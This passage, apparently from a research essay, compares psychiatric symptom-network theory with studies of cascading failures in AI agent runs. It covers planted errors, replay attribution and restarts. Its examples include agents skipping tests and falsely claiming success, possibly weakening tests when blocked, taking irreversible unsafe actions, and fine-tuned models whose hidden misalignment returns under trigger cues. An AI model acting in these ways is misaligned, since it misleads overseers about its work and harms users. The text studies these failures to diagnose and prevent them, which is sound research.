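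Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, compared models of how errors are distributed over time. At each step, they checked the state of the task implied by the agent's record against its actual state, and they treated consecutive steps with a large discrepancy as one episode of error. In simulated customer service for an online shop, these episodes were more clustered than independent errors would be. In a Markov model, what happens next depends only on the current state, which in the simplest version is either in error or not in error. A Markov model explained only part of the pattern, as did two other models that allow for occasional very long episodes.

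Other models can easily fit recorded agent runs better than a model of independent errors does. An agent that wrongly believes a customer's order has shipped remains wrong at every step until it corrects that belief, so one mistake can make many consecutive steps wrong without causing a second mistake. Combining runs with different error rates would also make errors look more clustered than they would at a single fixed rate.

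Song and Cai's results also differed between test environments. In a simulated household, agents left false beliefs fairly easily, whereas the strong network of four failures tends to stay in its fully failing state. In a puzzle, the stress added by the experimenters predicted collapse very well, with an AUROC of 0.979. Pressure that arose naturally during tasks predicted later failure only modestly.

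Wang and colleagues model a run as being in one of three states: clean, contaminated or permanently failed. In their illustration, at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. About 10% of runs avoid permanent failure for 100 steps if contaminated runs never recover, compared with about 60% if contaminated runs have a 25% chance of recovering at each step. The damage from a mistake therefore depends heavily on how long it goes uncorrected.

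These numbers are invented, and real ones would be difficult to estimate from recorded runs. A run may stay contaminated for a long time because of its first mistake, or because the task was too hard for the model from the start. An experimenter can separate these two causes by inserting the same mistake into some runs and not others.

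## Experiments that change one failure and measure the others

If an experimenter plants a mistake in a randomly chosen half of the runs, hard tasks will be about equally common in both halves. Any later difference too large to be chance must then come from the planted mistake. Psychiatrists would like to run the same experiment on symptoms, but they can rarely change one symptom without directly changing others.

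### Why treatments rarely change one symptom

*The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* gives the example of a clinician who tests whether medication steadies people's moods by starting a peer support group that encourages them to take it. The group may also give its members company and something to do, which could steady their moods without any medication. Philosophers call an intervention like this fat-handed, because it changes its target and also other things that affect the outcome. The problem is worse when symptoms overlap, as depressed mood and loss of pleasure do, because it is hard to imagine a treatment for one that doesn't act directly on the other.

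Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that psychological interventions are likely to be both soft and fat-handed. A soft intervention shifts its target without fixing it at a chosen value, so the target's other causes keep acting. For example, a sleep course makes good nights more likely, but worry and noisy neighbours still keep some people awake. Eronen adds that researchers can realistically hold other influences constant only by comparing groups, and a difference between groups doesn't show what causes what in any one person.

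A fat-handed treatment, which affects more than its target, can produce results that either side of the dispute can explain. If a course for insomnia also relaxes people, their anxiety may fall because they sleep better, as a network theorist would expect, or because the course reduced a general distress that had been causing both problems.

### Treating insomnia in 3,755 students

*The effects of improving sleep on mental health (OASIS)* (Freeman, Sheaves and colleagues, 2017) reports the strongest human test of this kind. The researchers recruited 3,755 students with insomnia at 26 British universities and randomly assigned about half to an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on habits and beliefs about sleep. The rest received their usual care, which for most meant little or no treatment. The course had six sessions of about 20 minutes and did not address paranoia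 or hallucinations.

After ten weeks, insomnia had fallen by 1.11 standard deviations relative to the control group, a large effect. Paranoia had fallen by 0.19 and hallucinations by 0.24, both small effects that were still present at 22 weeks. Depression fell by 0.48 and anxiety by 0.33. Symptoms of mania rose by 0.31, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the course simply lowered one general condition behind every symptom. But the mania questionnaire includes questions about cheerfulness and self-confidence, so part of that rise may only reflect students feeling better.

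Only 39% of students in the treatment group and 61% in the control group answered the questionnaires at week 10, and only 18% of the treatment group reached the sixth session. Freeman and colleagues tested several assumptions about the students who didn't answer, and the main results held. For example, the difference in paranoia would still have been significant if the missing members of the treatment group had scored two points worse than expected.

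It is harder to show that the improvement in sleep caused the other improvements. Freeman and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which compares paranoia in the two groups and then repeats the comparison after adjusting for each student's sleep. The course lowered paranoia by 2.27 points, on a scale from 16 to 80, and the analysis attributed 1.31 of those points (58%) to better sleep. For hallucinations the share was 39%. When they used sleep at week 3 to explain symptoms at week 10, so that the supposed cause came first, the shares were 30% for paranoia and 21% for hallucinations. The researchers had planned a mediation analysis in the trial's protocol, *Effects of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia on the mental health*, before they saw the results.

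Random assignment doesn't secure this part of the argument, because it determined who got the course but not whose sleep improved. A student whose exams had just ended might sleep better and also feel less suspicious of other people, and the analysis would count some of the drop in suspicion as an effect of sleep. The course also taught relaxation and mindfulness, which might reduce distress directly. And the students knew whether they were taking the course, so those who expected to feel better may have rated themselves better on every questionnaire.

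Freeman and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out reverse causation, in which less paranoia leads to better sleep. They consider the evidence for it weak because paranoia at week 3 explained only 3.8% of the later improvement in sleep. But a low figure was almost inevitable, because the course had lowered paranoia by only 0.15 standard deviations by week 3, while it had improved sleep by 1.11 by week 10. Even if lowering paranoia by one standard deviation improved sleep by a full standard deviation, paranoia would have explained only 0.15/1.11, or 14%, of the improvement. The published percentages imply that a fall of one standard deviation in paranoia went with a later improvement of roughly 0.28 standard deviations in sleep, whereas an improvement of one standard deviation in sleep went with a later fall of only about 0.09 in paranoia. These estimates are rough and the associations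 may not be causal, but they give no reason to think that the influence runs mainly from sleep to paranoia.

A 2020 review, *Sleep and schizophrenia*, calls the trial "the most definitive evidence to date" that insomnia contributes to paranoia and hallucinations, while noting that the participants were not patients. The trial does seem to be stronger evidence than studies that only observe people, which cannot exclude a common cause, as *Insomnia, negative affect, and psychotic experiences* acknowledges about its own results. The trial established that a course aimed at sleep reduces other symptoms, but even with thousands of participants, it remains uncertain how much of the reduction came through sleep.

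### Rewriting an agent's history

Experiments on agents can be much cleaner, because an experimenter can change one line of the record and rerun the model from there. The edit also need not be soft, because the experimenter chooses the line's exact text.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this freedom to test for self-conditioning. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. If the total was 57 and the next word was worth −64, the right answer was −7. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first set of tests, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its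 attempts.

To find out why accuracy declined, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format. They set the share of these answers that were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so inherited errors did not count as new ones.

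The models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when every answer in the history was correct, so their own mistakes cannot explain that decline. It fits earlier evidence that models do worse as the context grows. Adding wrong answers to the history lowered accuracy further, and more wrong answers lowered it more. Length cannot explain this additional decline, because the correct and incorrect histories covered the same number of turns.

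Larger models lost less accuracy as the task got longer. Three very large models, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at inferring what kind of text they are continuing, which helps when the text contains good examples and hurts when it contains mistakes.

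The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking mode on, which makes them reason at length before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Gemma 3 models that showed their working when asked still got worse as errors accumulated. Reinforcement learning may have trained the thinking models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. The set-up also deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, so they started each turn afresh, and the reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected did not refer to previous answers.

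This is good evidence of contagion, but only within one kind of failure, since wrong sums led to more wrong sums. The models also date from 2025, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something similar to self-conditioning had occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These figures are much weaker evidence than the experiment, because an agent that keeps repeating a mistake may be imitating itself or may be stuck on a task it can't do.

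### An error that the model copies correctly

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, on a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code in capital letters, add two numbers and copy a random token. If the code had appeared before, it had to mark the record as a duplicate instead. Each part of the answer can fail separately, so the task works as a small version of an agent run with several failure types.

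Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed a single number in each of 20 new runs, raising the count in the model's own recorded answer by 10 at around step 100. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high when Serval checked it 16 to 20 steps later.

If the planted error had made the model generally careless, it should have started to skip or repeat numbers, and the count would have been wrong by varying amounts. Instead, the model kept correctly adding one to a wrong number. Sinha and colleagues would score each of those additions as correct. But someone who compared each line with the true count would mark them all as errors and conclude that one wrong step almost guarantees another.

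In the invented coding run, the agent's belief about config.yaml is an inherited value in the same sense. The edit and the attempted reload followed from that belief, so they don't show that the first mistake made the agent worse at its job.

Another of Serval's experiments comes close to measuring the effect of one failure on another. Inserting irrelevant text before each record disrupted the counting so badly that about 63% of lines on one computer had the wrong count. The model made mistakes in the codes and sums on 0.58% of the steps that required them, compared with 0.77% without the irrelevant text. A record full of wrong counts therefore did not visibly make the sums worse, though it may have made them slightly worse, since results from a second computer are compatible with an increase of up to about 60%. The irrelevant text could also have had other effects that masked an increase.

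Serval's original scoring was misleading on this question because it allowed only one label per line and gave counting errors priority over code and sum errors. On the first computer, this hid 22 of the 44 code and sum errors the model made with the irrelevant text present, so wrong counts seemed to go with better arithmetic. A study of agent failures that allows only one label per step would have the same problem, because each failure would appear to prevent the others.

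The model also became worse at recognising duplicates late in the run, and some of this decline happened without any earlier error. Among steps with no earlier errors, Serval found 3 duplicate errors in 2,682 steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 steps after it. Five errors are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that failures may become more common towards the end of a run even if none causes another.

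### Replaying a failed run

Planting an error shows what effects a mistake can have. Replay methods instead look for the step that caused a run to fail. They replace one step in the failed run, let the agent redo everything after it, and check whether the outcome changes.

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, have a language model propose K small corrections to each step of a failed run, with K = 3 in their experiments. Each step then gets a causal responsibility score:

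score of step i = 1 if at least one of the K corrections leads to success, and 0 otherwise

The system uses two more model calls to critique each attribution and keeps the attributions with enough support. Across four benchmarks of mathematics, programming and web research, it found a successful correction for 555 of 1,299 failed runs (43%).

The weakness of this score is that a rerun can succeed by luck. Suppose that, from any point in a failed run, the agent would succeed on 20% of reruns even if the replacement step were no better than the original. The chance that at least one of three reruns succeeds is

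1 − (1 − 0.2)³ = 0.49

so about half of the steps would get a score of 1 without being responsible for anything. The score needs a comparison with reruns from the same point in which the step stays as it was. The risk is smaller in programming tasks, where a corrected program gives the same result each time the system runs it.

For web research, the system used a language model to predict whether the corrected run would succeed instead of rerunning the later steps. A manual check of 30 repairs on each of the two benchmarks found that 91% and 86% held up. The model that proposed the corrections also had the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Withholding the answer lowered performance by 21 percentage points on one web benchmark and 6 on the other. A correction informed by the answer may do more than undo a mistake, like a fat-handed treatment, which affects more than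 its intended target.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) deals with chance more directly. Its basic operation is to have the same model write a step again, with no hint about what went wrong. The method then continues the run many times and reports how often the run ends badly, with a confidence interval.

Another problem is that replaying from one step also redraws every later step. In the coding run, suppose the model picks the wrong file 40% of the time and nothing else affects whether the service gets fixed. If the experimenter replays from step 2, where the agent lists the folder, failures fall from 100% to 40%, even though the agent listed the folder correctly. Replaying from step 3, where it chooses the file, also gives 40%. Replaying from step 4 gives 100%, because the agent has already chosen the wrong file. Shah therefore blames the latest step from which a replay still makes a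 clear difference, which here is step 3.

The rule finds the last good opportunity to rescue the run, which may not be where the trouble began. If running the tests at step 7 would have exposed the earlier mistake, a replay from step 7 would also save some runs, and the rule would attribute the failure to the skipped check. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite rule, looking for the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. Its method infers that step from the record without rerunning anything. It matched the benchmark's label for 29% of failures in hand-built teams of agents and 52% in automatically generated ones.

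Some failures happen only when two steps both go wrong. Shah tested this on an artificial run in which each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time. Keeping both mistakes guarantees failure, while redrawing both steps gives a failure rate of 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, so the two mistakes together account for 91 percentage points. Replaying from the earlier step lowers the failure rate by 91 points and replaying from the later one lowers it by 70, which adds up to 161 points. Shah instead divides the 91 points between the steps with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages the difference each step makes over every combination of other steps. The estimates were 44 and 45 points, close to the correct 45.5 each.

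Tests with known answers are valuable because no one knows the true cause of most real failures. But Shah's tests used artificial runs, and the demonstrations used simulated tools. With real tools, an agent that has sent an email or deleted a customer's data cannot redo the step unless the experimenter can restore everything the first attempt changed.

Both replay methods measure whether the task succeeds, and neither was designed to decide between hidden conditions and networks. Under either view, an agent needs to edit the right file to fix the service, so a successful replay with the right file fits both. The agent in that replay may still skip the tests and claim that they passed. To learn whether the false belief caused those failures, an experimenter would have to record them separately in every replay.

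### Why errors still cluster in real runs

Wrong steps may follow one another so often in recorded runs partly because reasoning protects models from imitating their earlier errors but not from relying on a false premise. In the running-sum task, the words and their values stay in the context, so a model can recompute the total without trusting its earlier answers. The coding agent never opened the start-up code, so it can't work out which file the service reads by thinking harder about its record. It has to doubt its belief and check the code. Better reasoning could even make matters worse for a while by helping the agent find sensible next steps from a false starting point.

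Damage to the environment may explain more of it in real agents, since Sinha and colleagues' task had no files or settings to damage. Real agents may also lack the protection. The thinking models in the experiment could not see their earlier reasoning, but some harnesses keep it in the record, where a mistaken thought can influence later ones.

Some of the clustering may come from heterogeneity, or from labels that count each consequence of one mistake separately, rather than from contagion. All of these explanations probably contribute. Imitation seems the least likely to be the main one in agents that reason before they act, because it is the only one that Sinha and colleagues tested in thinking models, and they found no sign of it. That conclusion is based on one family of models doing simple arithmetic, so it could easily change.

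### Planting each failure in turn

The studies above change one kind of error and then mostly measure the same kind, or only whether the task succeeds. In one partial exception, Jhaveri and colleagues found that rejections made Gemma more likely to open a forbidden answer key but no worse at arithmetic. However, a rejection happens to the model and is not the model's own failure. In another, Lee and colleagues traced how emotional states spread between answers, but not how task failures do. A direct test would plant each failure type in a real agent's run and measure all the others.

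The experimenter would save the agent's record and a copy of its files partway through a task, then run many continuations from that point, some with a planted failure and some without. Planted text should come from other runs of the same model so that it resembles what the model normally writes, and the files must match what the text describes. Each planted failure also needs its own control, such as a true sentence in place of a false one or valid commands in place of invalid ones. Otherwise, the experimenter couldn't separate the effect of the failure from the effect of adding any text at all.

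The counts should leave out consequences that follow from the planted failure by definition. The table gives possible versions for the four failures in the coding run.

| Planted failure | What the experimenter inserts | What not to count as a new failure |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | A wrong sentence about which file the service reads | Edits that would be right if the sentence were true |
| Invalid commands | Three malformed commands and their error messages | Repeats of the same commands |
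| Skipped check | A remark that an earlier change is too small to test | A claim that the tests of that change passed |
| False report | A progress note that wrongly says an earlier part works | Repeats of the same claim |

A judge who doesn't know which continuations contain a planted failure would then label all four types of failure separately. This would give twelve effects, one for each ordered pair of different failures. These effects have a direction, unlike the edges of a symptom network. For instance, the skipped check might lead to false reports, while false reports have no effect on later checks.

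Under a fixed hidden condition, all twelve effects should be close to zero, while direct links should make some of them clearly different from zero. If failures act only by raising a shared state, the effects should follow a stricter pattern. Let k_i be how far planting failure i raises the state, and a_j the loading of failure j. Then

change in the log-odds of failure j = k_i × a_j

If a single shared state causes the failures, and planting invalid commands raises the log-odds of a skipped check twice as much as planting a false belief does, it should also raise the log-odds of a false report twice as much. Direct links between failures need not produce the same ratio, so a clear departure from it would count against a single shared state. Small departures would mean little, because this prediction ignores how the state fades and builds up again during a run.

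The experiment is feasible. Detecting a rise in one failure from 10% to 20%, with the usual 80% chance of finding a real effect, takes about 200 runs with the planted failure and 200 without. Four planted failures with their controls would need about 1,600 runs, or roughly 2,700 after correcting for twelve comparisons. Detecting a smaller rise, from 10% to 15%, would need about 5,400 runs for the same four failures, even without the correction.

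Planting failures shows what they can cause, but not how much of the clustering in ordinary runs is due to them. To measure that, the experimenter should also correct failures that arose naturally. Suppose an agent skips its tests in 40% of runs in which it has formed a false belief and in 10% of the others. The experimenter takes the runs with the false belief, corrects it in a random half before the agent acts on it, and lets all the runs continue. If the agent skips the tests in 12% of the corrected runs, the belief caused nearly all of the difference. If it still skips them in 37%, the belief was mostly a sign that the run was already going badly.

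## Which interventions each view recommends

A developer whose agent keeps failing can change the model, the task, the record the model reads, or the files it works on. Which of these will help depends on why the failures occur together.

### What the equations imply

In the factor model, only θ connects the failures. In the earlier example, lowering θ from 1 to 0 would reduce false beliefs from 73% of runs to 27% and skipped checks from 50% to 27%. Correcting every false belief would leave skipped checks at 50%. If θ is a disposition in the model's weights, the developer can retrain the model, block or steer the internal feature responsible, or switch to another model. If θ is the difficulty of the task, the developer can use a stronger model or make the task easier. In either case, running the agent again doesn't change the failure rates, because θ stays the same.

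A network gives the developer more places to intervene. In the strongly connected network of four failures (b = −3, w = 2), removing triggers, such as a misleading file name, lowers b. At b = −4, the network would have no failures about 90% of the time instead of 40%. But once all four failures were active, each would still have only a 12% chance of clearing when its turn came, so removing triggers prevents failures much better than it ends them. Cutting links lowers w, and at w = 0.5 all four failures are almost never active together.

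Catching errors early also helps. The strong network's chance of reaching full failure before returning to a clean state rises from 23% with one active failure to 50% with two and 77% with three. If all four failures are active, the developer can reset the run, which clears them at once but leaves b and w unchanged, so the failures can start again. Centrality scores are a poor guide to which failure to target because they ignore the direction of the links.

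In the combined model, the developer can lower the state's resting level, μ, or the amount k by which each failure raises it. With the values used earlier (μ = 0, ρ = 0.8, k = 1), the chance of a failure is 5% at the start of a run and 36% after three failures in a row. Lowering μ by 1 reduces these figures to 2% and 17%. Halving k leaves the starting chance at 5% but reduces the chance after three failures to 14%. An agent that works well until it meets setbacks therefore needs a lower k, while one that fails from the first step needs a lower μ. A reset also helps, because the state returns to μ when the record is empty.

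### Predictions for the coding agent

The table shows what each account predicts for several remedies in the invented run, where the agent chose the wrong file at step 3 and skipped the tests at step 7. The "shared state" is the pressure that failed attempts might build up.

| What the developer does | Hidden disposition | Network of failures | Shared state that failures raise |
|---|---|---|---|
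| Starts again with an empty record and the original files | All four failures remain as likely | A clean run, unless the agent picks the wrong file again | A clean run, unless new setbacks raise the pressure |
| Deletes config.yaml beforehand, or corrects the file name at step 3 | No false belief, but the other failures stay as common | The other failures become rarer | The other failures become rarer |
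| Removes the failed commands from the record after step 6 | Skipped tests and false reports stay as common | Both become rarer if the failed commands led to them | Both become rarer, because the pressure falls |
| Makes the harness run the tests at step 7 | False reports stay as common | False reports become rarer, and a failing test may expose the wrong file | False reports may become rarer, but a failing test is another setback |
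| Retrains or steers the model to lower the shared condition | All four failures become rarer | No change, unless the training also removes a trigger or a link | Failures that follow setbacks become rarer |
| Lets a different model continue from step 7 | Later failures occur at the new model's own rate | Later failures stay likely if the new model has the same links | The result depends on how the new model reacts to setbacks |

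Correcting the file name is the best way to distinguish the hidden-disposition account from the other two. Lowering the pressure while leaving the failed commands in the record would then distinguish a network from a shared state.

The columns describe pure cases. In a real agent, correcting the file name might prevent a third of the skipped tests, and knowing that share would help the developer more than knowing which account is right.

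### Treating the model

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to prevent emergent misalignment while it was forming. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to give bad financial advice, which made 40% of its answers to unrelated test questions misaligned. Comparing the model before and after, they picked out 20 internal features that could both cause misconduct in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one. They then repeated the fine-tuning with an added penalty:

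total loss = fine-tuning loss + λ × blocking loss

The blocking loss is zero unless training pushes one of the 20 features past its level in the original model, in the direction associated with misconduct. At λ = 1,000, misalignment fell from 40% to 21%. At λ = 100,000, it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu got better results with an intermediate setting when they reused the same features while training on six kinds of bad advice or insecure code. On average, this setting cut misalignment by 93%, added 2.7 percentage points of incoherent answers, and made the model about 4% worse at the narrow task it was learning.

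The model still learned the narrow task, which was a bad behaviour such as giving wrong advice. In the factor model's terms, training raised b_i for one failure while the penalty kept θ low. Penalising randomly chosen features, or those that had changed most, reduced misalignment only partly or not at all. This is good evidence that the 20 features represent much of the underlying condition that spreads misconduct.

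The original 20 features don't account for all of the misconduct. When training continued for several more passes through the data, misconduct gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found new features in the same layer that could control it, and blocking these along with the original 20 kept misconduct lower. This fits the view that several internal conditions can produce the same misconduct. It also creates a problem for monitoring, because a blocked feature will stay low even if misconduct has returned by another route.

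Corrective training is simpler than steering and seems more dependable. It worked quickly on a misaligned GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that steering against the persona feature almost eliminated misconduct in a model trained on insecure code, but not in one trained on bad legal advice.

A model that passes the usual tests after treatment may still have the disorder. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions fell to nearly zero. The rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%, when a system prompt told the model to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data.

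Diluting bad training data hid far more misalignment. After training on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions but 22.3% of the time with the Python prompt. In another test, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

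These results are stronger evidence against relying on dilution than against corrective training, after which the relapse was slight. They matter for coding agents because, if training on insecure code caused an agent's bad habits, its everyday work will contain the cues that bring them back, while a safety test made of general questions may contain none. A developer should therefore test a treated model on work that resembles the data that caused the fault.

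All these experiments scored single answers, so none shows that treating the model makes failures cluster less within a long run. No one has yet identified a feature to block for the coding agent's possible tendency to settle for whatever looks finished. The evidence for lowering a shared state is also preliminary, since the results from steering Claude and fine-tuning Gemma don't come from agents on long tasks.

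### Cutting links during a run

The simplest way to stop a model from imitating its errors is to remove them from its context. In the running-sum task that revealed self-conditioning, Sinha and colleagues limited Gemma 3 12B's context to its most recent turns. The model kept adding correctly for longer when this window was shorter.

The remedy suits that task unusually well because each new total depends only on the previous total and the new word. In the coding run, a window of four steps would have removed the false sentence about config.yaml by step 8. But it would also have removed the folder listing from step 2, which was the agent's only sign that settings.toml existed.

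Telling models to check themselves was less effective. Sinha and colleagues told them to check the previous total on every turn and recalculate it from the beginning if necessary. Gemma 3 models that showed their working did better at first, but the checking filled their context window sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Qwen3's thinking models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

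A reminder from outside the model worked much better. The model never corrected Serval's planted counting error by itself, but when Serval put the last correct count in front of every later message, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs.

In a harder test, irrelevant text before each record led to counting errors in 15 of 20 runs. Adding the exact reminder before each record prevented all of these errors, while neutral text of the same length did not help. A single reminder just after the first error was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, four recovered and stayed correct, four recovered but later went wrong again, and five never recovered.

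Serval's own program supplied the correct count, so the experiment shows that a model will use a true statement but doesn't show that a harness can always supply one. Other additions that looked helpful made the model perform worse. When Serval repeated the task's rules before every record, the model soon made mistakes recognising duplicates in all eight runs on one computer and lost count in six of them.

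A coding agent's harness can easily supply some facts. For example, it can detect whether the tests have run since the last edit, and could report this before every step. It can't detect which file the service reads unless someone writes a check for that.

### Repairing an error after someone notices it

The advice to catch the first error assumes that an agent can repair it once it knows about it. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested this assumption at 129 points where an agent had just made a mistake of its own. Up to 12 models continued from each point with one of four levels of help: none, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, or a repair plan.

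In one group of tasks, the models carried out scripted requests with software tools. When an error in this group had a known fix, they corrected it in 10 of 228 runs without help and in 70 of 228 when given a plan. Notifying them of the error or giving its location made almost no difference. Only 37 of the 70 corrected runs were complete recoveries, in which the models also finished the task and left everything else intact. Open-weight models given a plan corrected the error in 57 runs but later undid the correction in 10 of them.

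A warning about an error therefore seems to help little without instructions for fixing it. The models were mostly continuing another model's work, so an agent might handle its own mistakes differently. Task success was also a poor guide to whether an error had been repaired. In tasks involving personal apps, 40 of 84 successful runs left the original error in place, including a duplicate payment in some runs.

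### Choosing among finished runs

Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout to judge the steps of a run, then used it to choose the best of several finished attempts at each task. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 445 attempts in all, this raised the success rate from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%. The gain was smaller on a benchmark of software repairs, from 75.6% to 78.0%.

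Selecting among finished runs does not break a cascade, because any chain of failures in a rejected attempt has already happened and the next attempt is just as likely to contain one. Selection can raise success under any of the three accounts if some attempts succeed, so Scout's results don't favour the network view. It cannot help if a disposition or an impossible task makes every attempt fail.

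Rahman and colleagues suggest that a verifier could also flag the decisive error during a run, so that the agent could stop and back out. This would break the causal chain of failures, but it remains a proposal.

### When a restart helps

A restart makes sense when a new run has a better chance than the current one. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured both chances for an agent that repairs software. They took 47 failed runs, restored the agent's record and files at many points in each, and let the agent continue repeatedly to see how often it succeeded. Their rule is to restart at the first step t where

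R(remaining steps) − V(t) ≥ margin

V(t) is the chance of success if the agent continues from step t, and R is the chance that a new run succeeds within the remaining steps. In a calculation based on the measured chances, restarting at this point raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, and actual restarts confirmed the advantage. Restarting at the step that a language-model judge marked as the first mistake lowered expected success by 0.03 to 0.08.

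The judges' labels were a poor guide because, for 66% of them, the agent's chance of success didn't fall at the marked step. Presumably, the agent would often have repaired some of the mistakes that look serious in the record. But measuring these chances took an average of 331 continuations per failed run, so a developer would need a signal that requires less computation to apply the rule routinely.

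Wang and colleagues annotated 95 failed runs and estimated that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56 others, the fault lay in a plan, a task description or a rule about when to stop, so a restored agent would repeat it. In the remaining four, the error had also reached shared state that a local restore doesn't cover.

These are a language model's judgements about finished records, not trials. A restored agent picks its words partly by chance, so it might write a better plan the second time, or repeat a mistake that the annotator expected it to avoid. Still, the estimate casts doubt on whether saved copies are enough by themselves. In the coding run, an agent restored from just before step 3 would still have two plausible configuration files and no reason to prefer the right one.

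### What the remedies cost

A reset discards what the agent has learned. An agent that spent 20 steps discovering that a service has no reload option may spend another 20 rediscovering it. Two designs are meant to preserve such lessons. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the record and the environment together but gives the agent a memory of its earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a tool that returns an agent to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong.

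The agent must call the reset tool itself and give a concrete reason, so it has to notice the problem first. The lesson it keeps can also preserve the mistake after the reset. For example, the note "Reloading config.yaml doesn't work, so restart the service" sounds useful, but it preserves the false belief that made the reset necessary, namely that reloading doesn't work.

Effects outside the saved files are harder to deal with. Dokme and colleagues proved that no available action could fix 15 of their 129 errors, and found a working fix for only 57. In the cases where they could establish exactly when repair became impossible, the mistaken action itself had made it so, and even an immediate warning would have come too late. Restoring an agent can add to the damage, because the agent may repeat an action that has already gone through, such as a payment. Running several attempts and choosing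 among them can also duplicate actions. Five attempts at a task that includes sending an email will send five emails unless the developer isolates the attempts.

Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their collection of runs, some in runs that solved the task, and 75% of these actions were irreversible. Irreversible actions have to be prevented beforehand, for example by requiring a person's approval or withholding permission to delete data.

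A developer can also hide a disposition by suppressing its visible signs. If the harness blocked every claim of success until the tests passed, false reports would disappear from the coding agent's logs. But if a tendency to settle for whatever looks finished had caused those reports, the agent would still have that tendency and might weaken the tests instead. The developer would also have lost the clearest sign of the problem. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some measurement separate from the treatment, such as a log of blocked claims or a set of tasks that the corrective training didn't cover.

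### A practical order of tests

It makes sense to begin with tests that take little effort and don't change the model. The developer should first repeat the task several times from a clean start, recording every failure type as well as the outcome. When Shen and colleagues ran their agent eight times on each of 150 tasks, it succeeded every time on 77 tasks and never on 28. If an agent always fails, the cause is probably something that all the runs share. This could be a disposition, but it could also be a leftover config.yaml that starts the same chain every time, so the developer should remove likely triggers and repeat the runs. Eight failures in a row are also compatible with a success rate of up to about 31%, so a few more runs may be worthwhile.

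If the results vary, the developer can next restart a failed run from several points partway through, restoring the record and files at each point and continuing many times from there. In the coding run, if continuations from step 2 usually succeed and those from step 4 usually fail, the damage occurred at step 3. To find out whether the damage persists through the text or the environment, the developer can correct the false sentence and leave the edited file in place, then do the reverse. This requires a reproducible environment. Shen and colleagues were able to reproduce the environment for 70 of the 94 runs they tried, and dropped the rest.

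The third test is to correct one failure and count the others, then compare the counts with those from runs continued from the same point without the correction. If correcting the file name makes skipped tests and false reports much rarer, the developer should work on how the agent identifies the right file, perhaps by having it read the start-up code before any edit. If both remain as common as in the uncorrected runs, a lasting condition becomes more likely, and changing the model is worth the expense.

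The easiest change is to let another model continue from the same point. Models can differ greatly in how well they recover from an error. In customer-service tasks with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol with a repair plan fully recovered from 13 of 18 errors, while Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 but fully recovered from none. Full recovery also required finishing the task and telling the user about the error. Steering and retraining should come last because they can change how the model behaves on every other task and therefore require the most retesting.

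The developer should instead start by taking the model out of use and examining it if an agent has caused serious harm, or if it misbehaves in separate conversations on unrelated subjects, which a cascade cannot explain.
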